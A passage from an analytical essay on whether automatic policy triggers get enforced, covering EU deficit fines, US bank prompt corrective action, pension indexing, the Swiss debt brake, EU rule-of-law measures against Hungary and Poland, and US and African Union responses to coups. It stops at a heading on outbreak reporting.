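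The EU has never fined a country for its deficit, but it has fined countries for misreporting their figures. Spain had to pay €18.9 million in 2015 after the Valencia region left health spending out of its accounts, and Austria had to pay €26.8 million in 2018 because the province of Salzburg misreported its finances. Ministers approved both fines under ordinary voting. Spain's fine was less than a hundredth of the deficit fine it escaped in 2016, and it was for a past error and didn't require unpopular cuts.

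Since 2024 each government has followed a spending path agreed for four to seven years, and a control account records how far its spending departs from the path. The maximum fine is now 0.05 per cent of output every six months until the country acts, small enough that the Commission might be willing to propose it. In July 2024 the ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. Only a year later, they used an escape clause in the new rules to let 15 countries exceed their paths to spend more on defence.

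Economists at the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, found that EU countries had met the Union's numerical budget limits a little over half the time since 1998. In 2015 the economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter found a similar rate for 23 national rules in 11 EU countries. He also found that governments moved closer to a limit after adopting it, even when they didn't comply. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found unusually many deficits close to the EU limit of 3 per cent of GDP. There were fewer large deficits than they would have expected without the limit, but also fewer surpluses, so some governments may have treated the limit as a target.

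### Prompt corrective action in banking

Bank regulators can be tempted to wait, because closing a bank brings immediate complaints and the bank might recover. GAO examined 72 cases in 1991 and concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. That year Congress required "prompt corrective action", which ties a regulator's duties to a bank's capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses. The main levels in force during the financial crisis of 2008 were:

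| Category | Capital | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take a further step, such as replacing managers |
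| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Banks also had to meet other ratios. A regulator can delay a closure if it documents why another course would work better, but the delay expires unless the regulator renews this finding every 90 days. Erasing a pay-as-you-go scorecard has no such time limit.

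The system seemed to work for years. GAO (2007) found that regulators generally followed the law in the cases it reviewed. The number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though GAO attributed the drop partly to a strong economy.

The crisis tested the system more harshly. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below the required capital between early 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of these failed. Another 25 failed without ever falling below the requirement. The law was supposed to close banks before they cost the deposit insurance fund much money, but all 270 caused losses. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, against 29.1 per cent for the other 25. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

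GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's loans go bad first, and its capital falls only when it records the losses. In early 2008 bad loans already made up 4.5 per cent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1.3 per cent at healthy ones. By the time capital crossed the threshold, many banks could no longer be saved. Nearly half failed after two or fewer quarters of being undercapitalised, and 40 per cent of the 270 entered the system below its first level, so the gradual steps had no time to work. The threshold was too close to the point of no return to satisfy the lead-time rule.

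Regulators had better information than this. In a review of 252 failed banks, GAO found that 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median bank on a list had been there for 631 days. Regulators could have acted on those warnings but often did not. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The law removed regulators' discretion only at the stage where it mattered least, and before that they still tended to wait.

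GAO recommended that regulators consider further triggers, based on measures such as loan quality or concentration in one kind of lending, but acknowledged that earlier triggers would also catch a larger number of healthy banks. The problem remained in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was still officially well capitalised when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

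The system can still be useful despite these failures. Officials told GAO that the 90-day rule helped state regulators close banks when the regulators were under pressure to keep them open, and that it gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raised their bids. They also said banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds.

### Triggers that work almost every year

American Social Security pensions have risen automatically with consumer prices since 1975. If average prices from July to September are higher than in the last such period that led to an increase, benefits rise by the same percentage the following January. The increase for 2026 was 2.8 per cent. Benefits don't fall if prices do. Before 1975 Congress had to vote for each increase. Since then its main interference has been a six-month delay in 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out of money.

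Medicare shows that an automatic response can also work when it takes money from people. The premiums for doctors' visits and prescription drugs change each year to cover a set part of expected costs. The standard premium for doctors' visits reached $202.90 a month in 2026. According to the trustees, these yearly adjustments keep this part of Medicare soundly financed indefinitely, although its rising costs burden patients and taxpayers. Nobody acts on the funding warning, which concerns largely the same costs.

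Legislators are more likely to override automatic increases when they are large. Britain's state pension normally rises by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Earnings growth reached 8.3 per cent when the end of pandemic job support distorted the figures, so Parliament suspended the earnings part for a year, and pensions rose by 3.1 per cent in April 2022.

The Swiss debt brake restrains spending rather than protecting it. Voters added it to the constitution in 2001 with 85 per cent in favour. Each year the federal government's planned spending may not exceed

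G = R × (Y*/Y),

where R is expected revenue, Y is expected output and Y* is the trend level of output. If revenue is 80 billion francs and output is 2 per cent below trend, the ceiling is about 81.6 billion, which allows a deficit of 1.6 billion. When output is above trend, the same formula requires a surplus. A separate account adds up later deviations. If the shortfall exceeds 6 per cent of annual spending, the government has to remove the excess within three years.

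Switzerland's debt brake has allowed some flexibility. Revenue fell short as soon as the rule took effect in 2003, and parliament gave itself several years to comply. Parliament can also approve extraordinary spending by a majority of all members in each chamber. It did so in the pandemic and later extended the deadline for making up the resulting shortfall to 2035. But before the pandemic, federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019. Swiss courts can't overturn the federal budget, so the decline depended on politicians and voters wanting to keep the rule. A strong economy also helped.

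### What separates the triggers that fired

| Trigger | Indicator and threshold | Who makes the determination | If nobody votes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Forecast deficit above a yearly limit | Comptroller General, then OMB | Uniform cuts | Cuts in three of five years, two later cancelled or reduced |
| Pay-as-you-go | New laws have a net cost | OMB | Uniform cuts | Never fired |
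| Medicare warning | General revenue above 45% of costs | Trustees | Nothing | 16 warnings; no law in response by 2021 |
| Medicare payment board | Forecast growth in spending per person above target | Chief actuary | Health secretary makes savings | Repealed before it met |
| 2013 sequester | No savings plan by January 2012 | Set by the deadline | Cuts begin | Fired two months late |
| EU deficit fines to 2011 | Deficit above 3% of output, without effective action | Finance ministers | Nothing | No fines |
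| EU deficit fines since 2011 | The same | Finance ministers | The Commission's proposal stands | No fines |
| Prompt corrective action | Bank capital below set ratios | Bank regulator | Rising restrictions, then closure | Usually fired, often too late |
| Social Security increases | Rise in consumer prices | Government statisticians | Pensions rise | One six-month delay since 1975 |
| Swiss debt brake | Planned spending above adjusted revenue | Federal finance officials | Ceiling applies | Mostly kept since 2003 |

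None of the triggers that required a new vote for each response produced responses reliably. A default response that takes effect without a vote therefore seems close to necessary, but pay-as-you-go had such a default and still failed because Congress could vote to cancel it. It also matters whether those who want to avoid a response can agree to cancel it, as they did in 2025 but not in 2013.

The size of each response affects whether the government overrides it. Suppose a response does 12 units of harm to the government's interests, and each override does 5 through lost support. The government will override a single response of 12. If the law divides it into four yearly steps of 3, the government will carry out each one, because an override would do more harm than the step. This works only if an override lasts a single year, since one vote to cancel all four steps would avoid 12 units of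 harm and cause only 5. American budget cuts tended to grow instead, because each evasion left the deficit or the scorecard further past its limit, which made the next response larger and harder to accept.

An automatic response is also more likely to happen if somebody would quickly notice that it was missing. If Social Security's yearly inflation increase were skipped, about 70 million people would each receive a smaller payment. In December 2013 Congress reduced the yearly inflation increase for working-age military retirees by one percentage point. Veterans' groups objected, and two months later Congress reversed the reduction for everyone already serving or retired. It paid for the reversal by adding another year of automatic cuts to Medicare and other programmes, a decade in the future. People who benefit from a smaller deficit can't identify their share of it, so few of them protested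 when Congress erased the scorecards.

Copying these features may not be enough to make a government obey a trigger. Congress had often raised pensions before it made the increases automatic, and most Swiss voters already wanted lower debt. In both cases the trigger saved people from repeating a decision they broadly supported. With ten cases, several from one country, we can't separate the effect of good design from that of existing support.

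A break-up of a leading AI developer would lack most of these advantages. It would be large and rare, and its benefits would be spread across people who might never know they had received them. A yearly charge would be much closer to the triggers that work if it rose with the developer's share of computing power and paid its customers' costs of switching to a rival. Those customers would notice if the payments stopped. But if the charge is small enough to survive politically, the developer may be able to pay it and keep growing.

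## How did the European Union respond to democratic decline in Hungary and Poland?

Democratic decline is harder to measure than the financial quantities used as triggers in budgets and banking, and the government responsible for it is unlikely to act. In the European Union, the other member states can respond instead, and they have tried to do so in Hungary and Poland. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and used a two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution and the electoral law. The Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 and brought the bodies that appoint and discipline judges under political control.

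The EU had two main instruments. Article 7 of the EU Treaty allows it to suspend a country's right to vote on EU decisions, but the cases against Hungary and Poland did not get past the first stage. A 2020 regulation allows the EU to withhold money from a member state, and member states used it in December 2022 to suspend about €6.3 billion for Hungary.

### The stages of Article 7

Article 7 protects the values listed in Article 2 of the treaty, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. It has three stages, and the accused country cannot vote in any of them. With 27 member states, the rules work out as follows:

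| Stage | Who may start it | Who decides | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of a clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission | Ministers in the Council | Four-fifths, or 21 of the other 26 | Any six governments |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | A third of the member states or the Commission | National leaders in the European Council | Unanimity, though abstentions don't count against it | Any one government |
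| Suspension of rights | Possible only after the second finding | Ministers in the Council | 19 of the other 26, with 65% of their population | Any eight governments, or a group with over 35% of the population |

The European Parliament must also consent to both findings. A finding of clear risk carries no penalty. Suspension can include the country's voting rights, but the country must still meet its obligations, such as paying into the budget.

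Two governments that protect each other can stop the procedure at the second stage. If Hungary votes against finding that Poland has breached the treaty, the finding fails even if the other 25 governments support it. Poland can do the same for Hungary, so each government has a strong reason to want the other to stay in power. Orbán said in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland. Later that year, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed that the EU act against both countries at once, so that neither could vote. But the treaty takes the vote only from "the Member State in question", and it isn't clear that a country facing one procedure would lose its vote in another.

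Unanimity among 26 governments is unlikely even without an alliance. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, they would all agree only 26 per cent of the time, whereas the four-fifths vote would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Within weeks of Poland's change of government in December 2023, Hungary had another protector in Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who said he would never agree to punish it.

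### Two procedures without a vote

The Commission started the Article 7 procedure against Poland on 20 December 2017, citing 13 laws passed in two years that had let politicians interfere with the courts. The European Parliament started the same procedure against Hungary on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It had 69 per cent without the abstentions but only 65 per cent with them, so Hungary sued, arguing that they should count. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Parliament had been right to leave them out.

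Ministers then held hearings, including eight on Hungary by May 2025, but never voted on whether there was a clear risk in either country. The treaty allowed this because the Council "may" make the finding and has no deadline. Ministers probably also saw little use in making it when one government was sure to veto the next step.

The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, five months after a coalition under Donald Tusk took office. The new government had presented a plan to restore the courts' independence. But President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto its laws, and few had passed.

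Hungary has changed far more of its law than Poland, yet its Article 7 case remains open. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz in April 2026, and he became prime minister on 9 May (Brussels Signal, 2026). By November his government had amended more than a hundred laws. On 24 November the EPP Group, the centre-right group to which Tisza belongs, argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches the EU's core values. In the European Parliament that day, the liberal Sophie Wilmès was willing to reconsider the case but not to write Hungary "a blank cheque", while Social Democrats, Greens and the Left wanted more proof (ABC Color, *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría*, 2026).

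The two cases differ mainly in who can end them. The Commission started the Polish case and could withdraw its proposal, while Parliament started the Hungarian one and needs a two-thirds majority to drop it. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, gives the threshold as 480 of 719 members. The EPP has 184 members and the three groups to its right, which always opposed the procedure, have nearly 200, so roughly another hundred votes would have to come from the Social Democrats and liberals.

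On 4 December, Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote at its December session on a political resolution calling on the EU institutions to end the Article 7 procedure against Hungary. Approving the resolution would not necessarily end the procedure. Tineke Strik, the Dutch member responsible for the file, had expected to finish her report in early 2027. One of her criteria is that Hungary repeal a law restricting children's access to books and films about homosexuality or changing gender. Magyar's government has not promised to repeal it.

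### The conditionality regulation

The second instrument, the conditionality regulation of December 2020, is narrower than Article 7. It lets the EU withhold money if breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The regulation applies if prosecutors ignore fraud involving EU grants, but usually not if a government redraws constituencies to suit itself or takes over a television station, even when this makes the government much harder to remove.

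The regulation is much harder to block. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council has a month, or up to three in exceptional cases, to decide by qualified majority. Hungary and Poland together had about 11 per cent of the EU's population, so they couldn't stop a measure without help from larger countries. Under the Commission's original 2018 draft, a measure would have passed unless a qualified majority voted against it, but the member states removed this rule.

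Hungary and Poland could still delay the regulation, because the EU's seven-year budget needed unanimous approval at the same time. In November 2020 they vetoed the budget and the pandemic recovery fund, together worth about €1.8 trillion. In December EU leaders agreed that the Commission would not propose any measure until it had written guidelines, and would not finish the guidelines until the Court of Justice had ruled on the regulation. The two governments brought their challenges in March 2021, almost at the end of the period allowed.

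The Court rejected both challenges on 16 February 2022. It held that the EU may make its funding depend on the rule of law, provided there is a genuine link between the breach and the budget. Without that requirement, the regulation would have been a way around Article 7. The requirement also prevents the EU from using the regulation against most damage to elections.

The Commission opened its first case, against Hungary, on 27 April 2022, almost 16 months after the regulation came into force and three weeks after Orbán won another two-thirds majority. In terms of the lead-time rule, the bargain had added more than a year to the time needed to reach a decision.

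### From suspension to partial release

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of the money in three of Hungary's cohesion programmes, which pay for projects such as roads and energy efficiency. The Commission's announcement, *EU budget*, notes that months of talks had already led Hungary to offer remedies. The 17 remedies included a new anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority. The Commission later found that Hungary hadn't done enough, but on 15 December the Council recognised some progress and reduced the suspension to 55 per cent, or about €6.3 billion. That week Hungary also lifted its vetoes on €18 billion of aid to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies.

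The Council also barred Hungary's "public interest trusts" from new EU grants. Orbán's government had created these foundations in 2021 to run universities and put politicians on their boards. According to Antena 3's *Ungaria sărbătorește deblocarea celor 4.2 miliarde de euro de către UE*, the decision shut nearly all Hungarian universities out of the student exchange scheme Erasmus+ and the research programme Horizon Europe.

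The €6.3 billion was only part of the money at stake. Separate rules for cohesion funds require a country to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the recovery fund pays only after a country meets agreed milestones. The Commission had blocked nearly all of Hungary's cohesion money, about €22 billion, under the Charter requirement.

The European Commission released €10.2 billion of Hungary's frozen cohesion funds on 13 December 2023, after Hungary had strengthened its judicial council and stopped officials from influencing which supreme court judges heard a case. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) notes that the conditionality regulation still blocked €6.35 billion. EU leaders met the next day to decide on membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto, and he left the room so that the others could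 agree. The Commission denied that the release was connected to the vote. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release in 2024, and in February 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court recommended annulling it because the reforms hadn't yet taken effect, according to Reuters' *EU court should annul resumption of EU payments to Hungary, adviser says* (2026).

Meanwhile the suspended money began to expire. Under the regulation, the EU can't carry suspended sums forward for more than two years, so Hungary lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later. Each loss was roughly half a per cent of its yearly output. Once the suspension was in place, these losses required no vote, and they were the only part of the EU's response that worked like an automatic trigger.

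### The reversal of 2026

Magyar had promised in his campaign to recover the money. Within weeks of taking office, he and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei* breaks this down into €10 billion from the recovery fund, €4.2 billion under the conditionality regulation and €2.2 billion that depends on academic freedom. Hungary also agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it.

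Hungary had a fixed deadline of 31 August to meet the conditions for its recovery money. Bonini (2026) notes that Hungary had been unable to carry out its original plan from December 2022, and the Council approved a revised plan in July. Magyar's government announced on the last day that it had met every condition, and the Commission was still assessing this claim in October.

On 9 September Hungary formally notified the Commission of its remedies under the conditionality regulation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). These included wider powers for the Integrity Authority, stricter rules on public contracts and the closure of the public interest trusts. The Commission proposed lifting the measures on 23 September and the Council agreed on 13 October, five months after Magyar took office. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln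 euros in EU funds* (2026) gives the sum released as €4.2 billion, so Hungary had permanently lost about €2.1 billion of the funds originally suspended.

Népszava's *Brüsszel feloldaná a magyar uniós pénzek egy részét* (2026) reports that about €2.7 billion in EU funds for Hungary remains frozen under the Charter of Fundamental Rights and €800 million under other conditions. The main unresolved issues are asylum and the rights of LGBT people. Three members of the European Parliament who visited Budapest in early October broadly welcomed the reforms but wanted to see whether they would work in practice. One of them, the German liberal Moritz Körner, warned that restoring the rule of law is harder than dismantling it.

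### Did the money work?

Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Social Democrat, says that withholding EU money worked. She argued in the November debate that Orbán could not have built his "mafia state" without that money, and that he lost power soon after the EU stopped paying (tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*). Her claim combines two possible effects of withholding the money, which might have changed what Orbán's government did or helped voters replace it.

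The EU's response changed the Hungarian government's conduct to a limited extent. Orbán's government created the Integrity Authority and carried out the judicial reform of 2023 because EU money depended on them. The reform also had some lasting use. According to the European Commission's yearly rule of law report (2026), the judicial council still exercised its new powers, and in January 2026, with Orbán in office, it defended judges who had come under undue pressure.

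The government gave up very little elsewhere. In the same week as the €10.2 billion release, Hungary's parliament created an office to investigate organisations with foreign funding. A year later the government offered a new law on the trusts, but the European Commission found that it didn't do enough to prevent conflicts of interest on their boards (*Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*). A European Parliament resolution (2025) cites the Commission's conclusion that Hungary had made no progress on all but one of the previous year's key recommendations. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million over asylum, plus €1 million a day until it complied, which it still didn't do.

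Poland followed a similar pattern, although the EU never used the conditionality regulation against it. The Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day in October 2021 over a chamber that disciplined judges, and the EU withheld payments from the recovery fund. The government abolished the chamber in 2022, but the Commission thought its replacement inadequate, and a further reform stalled in the Constitutional Tribunal.

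These results fit what political scientists had found in countries that wanted to join the EU. In a 2003 study of Latvia, Slovakia and Turkey, Frank Schimmelfennig, Stefan Engert and Heiko Knobel concluded that EU conditions worked when complying would do the government little political harm at home. In Slovakia, Vladimír Mečiar didn't change course even when the EU left his country out of membership talks, because the reforms would have weakened his hold on power. Voters replaced him in 1998, and the next government complied.

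Orbán had similar incentives. Public contracts and seats on the trusts' boards rewarded his allies, so giving up control of them would have harmed his party directly, while the whole country bore the loss of the billions.

An effect on voters is more plausible but harder to prove. Magyar could credibly promise to unlock the frozen EU funds, while Orbán could not, since few people expected the EU to release them to Fidesz. Tusk made a similar promise before the Polish election of October 2023, which Law and Justice also lost. The freeze may also have weakened Fidesz by leaving it with less money to distribute. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued in 2020 that EU funds had helped sustain Orbán's government, along with protection from allied parties in the European Parliament and the freedom of discontented citizens to move abroad.

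There are several other explanations for Orbán's defeat. Inflation passed 25 per cent in early 2023, the highest rate in the EU, and the economy then barely grew. In February 2024 Hungary's president resigned over her pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Magyar, until then a little-known Fidesz insider, became famous by denouncing the government during that scandal. He then united most opposition voters behind one party, which earlier challengers had failed to do. The electoral system that Fidesz designed gives the largest party extra seats, which helped Tisza win a two-thirds majority in 2026. Orbán had also been in power for 16 years, long enough for many voters to want a change whatever the EU did.

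These causes overlap. The freeze probably made the weak economy slightly worse, and corruption gave voters a reason to be angry and the EU a reason to withhold money. The freeze was also partial, since farm payments and older projects continued after 2022 and the Commission released €10.2 billion in 2023. A better test would compare the swing in districts that lost EU projects with that in similar districts that did not, though it would miss any nationwide effect.

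Withholding money can also help the government it is aimed at. Bernd Schlipphak and Oliver Treib warned in 2017 that governments can blame Brussels for interfering and present themselves as the nation's defenders. Orbán did this for years and still lost the 2026 election. His defeat is evidence against a strong backlash, but with only two elections to study and many other influences on the results, it doesn't show that the freeze decided either one.

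The money mattered most clearly after the election. With the recovery fund's deadline close and a large sum to gain, Magyar's government passed reforms quickly. It might have passed many of them anyway, because it had campaigned against corruption. It has moved much less on asylum and LGBT rights, even with €2.7 billion at stake, so the size of the reward alone doesn't explain its conduct.

### Would a numerical threshold have helped?

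Neither the treaty nor the regulation sets a fixed threshold for action. The treaty requires a "clear risk" and the regulation a "sufficiently direct" link, and politicians decide when a country's conduct meets those tests.

Fidesz rewrote Hungary's constitution and electoral law in its first two years in office, but the European Parliament didn't start the Article 7 procedure until 2018. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, until 2021, and Dobrev accuses the group of ignoring events in Hungary for more than ten years. The decline would have been harder to ignore if the treaty had required ministers to vote within six months whenever an agreed index of democracy fell by a fifth. The government's allies could still have voted no, but they would have had to do it in public.

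Precommitted responses would also have helped the EU answer complaints of bias, which now come mostly from the right. The Polish politician Patryk Jaki says that the EU froze his country's funds over measures like those it tolerates from Magyar, whose government has proposed cutting short the president's term. The newspaper Magyar Nemzet, which is sympathetic to Orbán, reports his speech in *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026). The comparison is disputable, because a government may remove an official either to capture an institution or to undo an earlier capture. But under discretionary rules, the EU can't easily show that it would have treated a hostile government the same way.

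That dispute also shows why a numerical index might not work. It could fall when a new government removes its predecessor's loyalists and rise when those loyalists pass a harmless-looking law. Scheppele coined "Frankenstate" in 2013 for a state assembled from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but do great harm in combination. A test that scored Hungary's laws one at a time might have missed that combined harm. A government could also pass laws to improve its score and then not apply them, which the visiting members of Parliament wanted to rule out in October.

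Article 7 failed even though the EU had enough evidence to act. By 2018 most of the European Parliament agreed that Hungary was at risk, and ministers heard the evidence repeatedly. A threshold with a deadline could have forced a vote at the first stage, but one allied member state could still have stopped the procedure at the second. Changing that rule would need the consent of every member state, including the allies.

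The recovery fund may be a better model. It set Hungary 27 specific conditions on courts, audits and corruption, and regular payments would not begin until Hungary had met them all, which Orbán's government never did. The Commission still had to judge whether each reform was adequate, but because non-payment was the default, withholding the money required no decision that a friendly government could block. However, such a list can only cover reforms thought of in advance, and a government that doesn't need the money can ignore it.

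### The dispute over the next budget

The EU is now negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034. In 2025 the Commission proposed combining most farm and regional money into one plan for each country and making each plan depend on the rule of law. This would put more money at risk under the same rules that had kept cohesion funds from Hungary.

The European Parliament (2026) wants the Commission to use its powers more readily. It regrets that the Commission treats the conditionality regulation as a last resort and criticises the Commission's secrecy about decisions not to act. It also objects to using the rule of law as a "bargaining chip" and argues that the EU could have suspended more than 55 per cent of three programmes.

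Italy's government wants to abolish the condition. Tommaso Foti, its minister for European affairs, said in September 2026 that "no form of financial conditionality of any kind is admissible" for the rule of law. Il Foglio's editorial *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) opposes him, arguing that taxpayers' money had reached oligarchs close to Orbán. Those who share Foti's view can cite the December 2023 release of funds as evidence that the Commission applies such conditions politically, but that release could equally support stricter rules for the Commission.

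The seven-year budget still needs unanimity, so any government that expects to lose money under the new rules can hold up the whole budget to weaken them, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020.

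## Do governments declare a coup, an outbreak or a treaty breach when declaring it obliges them to act?

EU ministers could leave the Article 7 cases open for years because nothing obliged them to vote. An American law on military coups has a similar gap. If soldiers overthrow an elected leader, the United States must stop most aid to the new government, and no vote is needed. But the State Department first has to conclude that a coup took place.

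### The American coup clause

Congress has restricted foreign aid after coups since the 1980s. The current provision, Section 7008, applies when a country's "duly elected head of government" loses power in a military coup, or in another coup in which the army plays a decisive role. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. Humanitarian relief and support for elections can continue, so the provision mainly stops military aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the law doesn't define "duly elected" and sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has occurred.

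On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, elected the year before, and suspended the constitution. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and the clause then had no waiver. Three weeks later the State Department said that the law did not require it to decide whether there had been a coup, and that deciding would not be in the national interest. When reporters asked whether officials had reached a private view, its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, replied that they had "determined that we do not need to make a determination", according to the transcript in Wittes (2013), *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday*.

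This is a nearly pure case of non-declaration, since the facts were public and the department had reviewed them. The administration still penalised Egypt, holding back F-16 fighters that July and other major weapons from October 2013 until March 2015. Without a determination, it could choose the size of the penalty and when to end it. One reporter asked why it had not sought an exception from Congress instead, and Congress did create one for Egypt the following year.

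Officials have also avoided the clause by choosing their words carefully. The State Department called the army's removal of the Honduran president in 2009 a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", the term used in the law at the time. In Niger in 2010, it noted that the ousted president had extended his rule illegally, which suggested that he was no longer duly elected. US officials called the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 a "popular uprising". The department suspended aid to Honduras and Niger anyway, but remained free to restart some programmes without waiting for an election.

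The department has applied the clause to other countries, including Mali, Myanmar and Guinea, and even to Thailand, a treaty ally, after the 2014 coup. Applying it to Thailand stopped less than $5 million of aid, while declaring a coup in Egypt would have put hundreds of times as much at risk.

The 2023 coup in Niger was a harder case. When soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July, the United States had about a thousand troops in the country and based drones there. American officials condemned the takeover and paused some aid, but didn't call it a coup until 10 October, 76 days later. They hoped the threat of losing the remaining aid would persuade the soldiers to back down. The plan was reasonable, because a threat stops being useful once it has been carried out, and under Section 7008 aid to the government could resume in full only after an election. The Council on Foreign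 Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for US policymakers, warns that an early declaration can turn a shaky attempt into a fait accompli, while a late one can look like acceptance. In Niger the delay failed. The soldiers kept power, and in March 2024 they ended military cooperation with the United States, which agreed to withdraw its troops by September.

A 30-day deadline would have limited the bargaining to a month. Congress had chosen a different remedy shortly before the coup. Its 2023 aid law lets the Secretary of State exempt a particular programme from the cut by certifying that the waiver serves national security. This override should make officials more willing to declare a coup, because they can keep the programmes they value most. It is too early to tell whether it works. The State Department has used it once, in 2024, for maritime security aid to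 Gabon, and still took more than two months to declare a coup in Niger when the waiver was available.

### Suspension by the African Union

The African Union (AU) suspended Egypt two days after the army removed Morsi, while American officials were still studying their own law. In November 2025, the AU also suspended Guinea-Bissau two days after soldiers announced that they had taken power (PBS).

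The AU's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states, makes these decisions under rules that African governments adopted in 2000 and strengthened in 2007. A suspended country can't take part in the Union's work. The perpetrators have six months to restore constitutional order, and they may not stand in the elections held to restore it. If they miss the deadline, they face measures such as travel bans and asset freezes.

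The council can probably act quickly because the governments that impose a suspension lose little by it. They don't lose a military base or a large aid programme. Many also fear coups at home, so they have a direct interest in deterring them.

The record has some clear exceptions. The council did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017, when the army pushed Robert Mugabe out, or Chad in 2021, when the military took over after the president's death and bypassed the constitutional successor. It did suspend Madagascar in October 2025, although the highest constitutional court had transferred power to the colonel who took over. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* attributes such differences to the lack of a stable standard for when a country has restored constitutional order.

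That problem is worst when a suspension ends. The rules bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow, but the AU readmitted Egypt in 2014 after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed Morsi, won the presidency. It also readmitted Gabon in 2025 after the coup leader there won. A soldier who expects this can treat suspension as a delay of a year or two.

The AU's rules are even weaker against leaders who stay in power without a coup. They prohibit an incumbent from refusing to leave after losing an election, and from changing the constitution in ways that prevent a democratic change of government. allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising* counts 20 coups between 2001 and 2022, six cases of constitutional manipulation and four refusals to leave office. Incumbents committed a third of these violations, but the AU rarely suspends a country when an incumbent is responsible.

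The AU did not suspend Guinea when President Alpha Condé replaced the constitution in 2020 and used the change to win a third term, but it suspended the country within five days when soldiers overthrew him in September 2021. In Tanzania's election of October 2025, the authorities kept the main opposition candidates off the ballot. The head of the AU Commission congratulated the president on her victory, and four days later the AU's own observers reported that the election had not met its standards. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2025) concludes that the AU has in effect overlooked undemocratic elections. The lawyer Chidi Anselm Odinkalu argues that the rule grew out of concern for people's right to take part in government, but now appears to protect those in power.

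Part of the difficulty is that soldiers on state television are easier to identify than an amendment that goes too far. But in Tanzania the Union had its observers' findings and still didn't act. The council's members are governments, and several have leaders who extended their own terms. Acting against soldiers protects these governments, but acting against an incumbent sets a precedent that could later apply to them. If a trigger for declining electoral competition required other governments to declare the decline, they would have the same reason not to.

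Some evidence suggests that suspension deters coups. In 2016 the political scientists Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel found fewer coup attempts in Africa after its governments began to punish them. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that researchers credit such restrictions with periods of fewer coups. These studies can't easily separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the end of the Cold War and faster economic growth, which came at about the same time. The threat of suspension may have deterred some attempts before 2020, but since then soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, all of which could expect to be suspended.

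Suspension has done less to reverse successful coups. In March 2025 the Peace and Security Council met representatives of six countries still in transition after coups. The Institute for Security Studies' *Dealing with coup transitions competently and with consistency* describes the Council's struggle to restore constitutional order in those countries. Ryan Cummings, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told DW that suspension has become the AU's only tool. Several military governments have found other partners, notably Russia, so exclusion from the AU matters less to them.

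### The 24-hour rule for outbreaks

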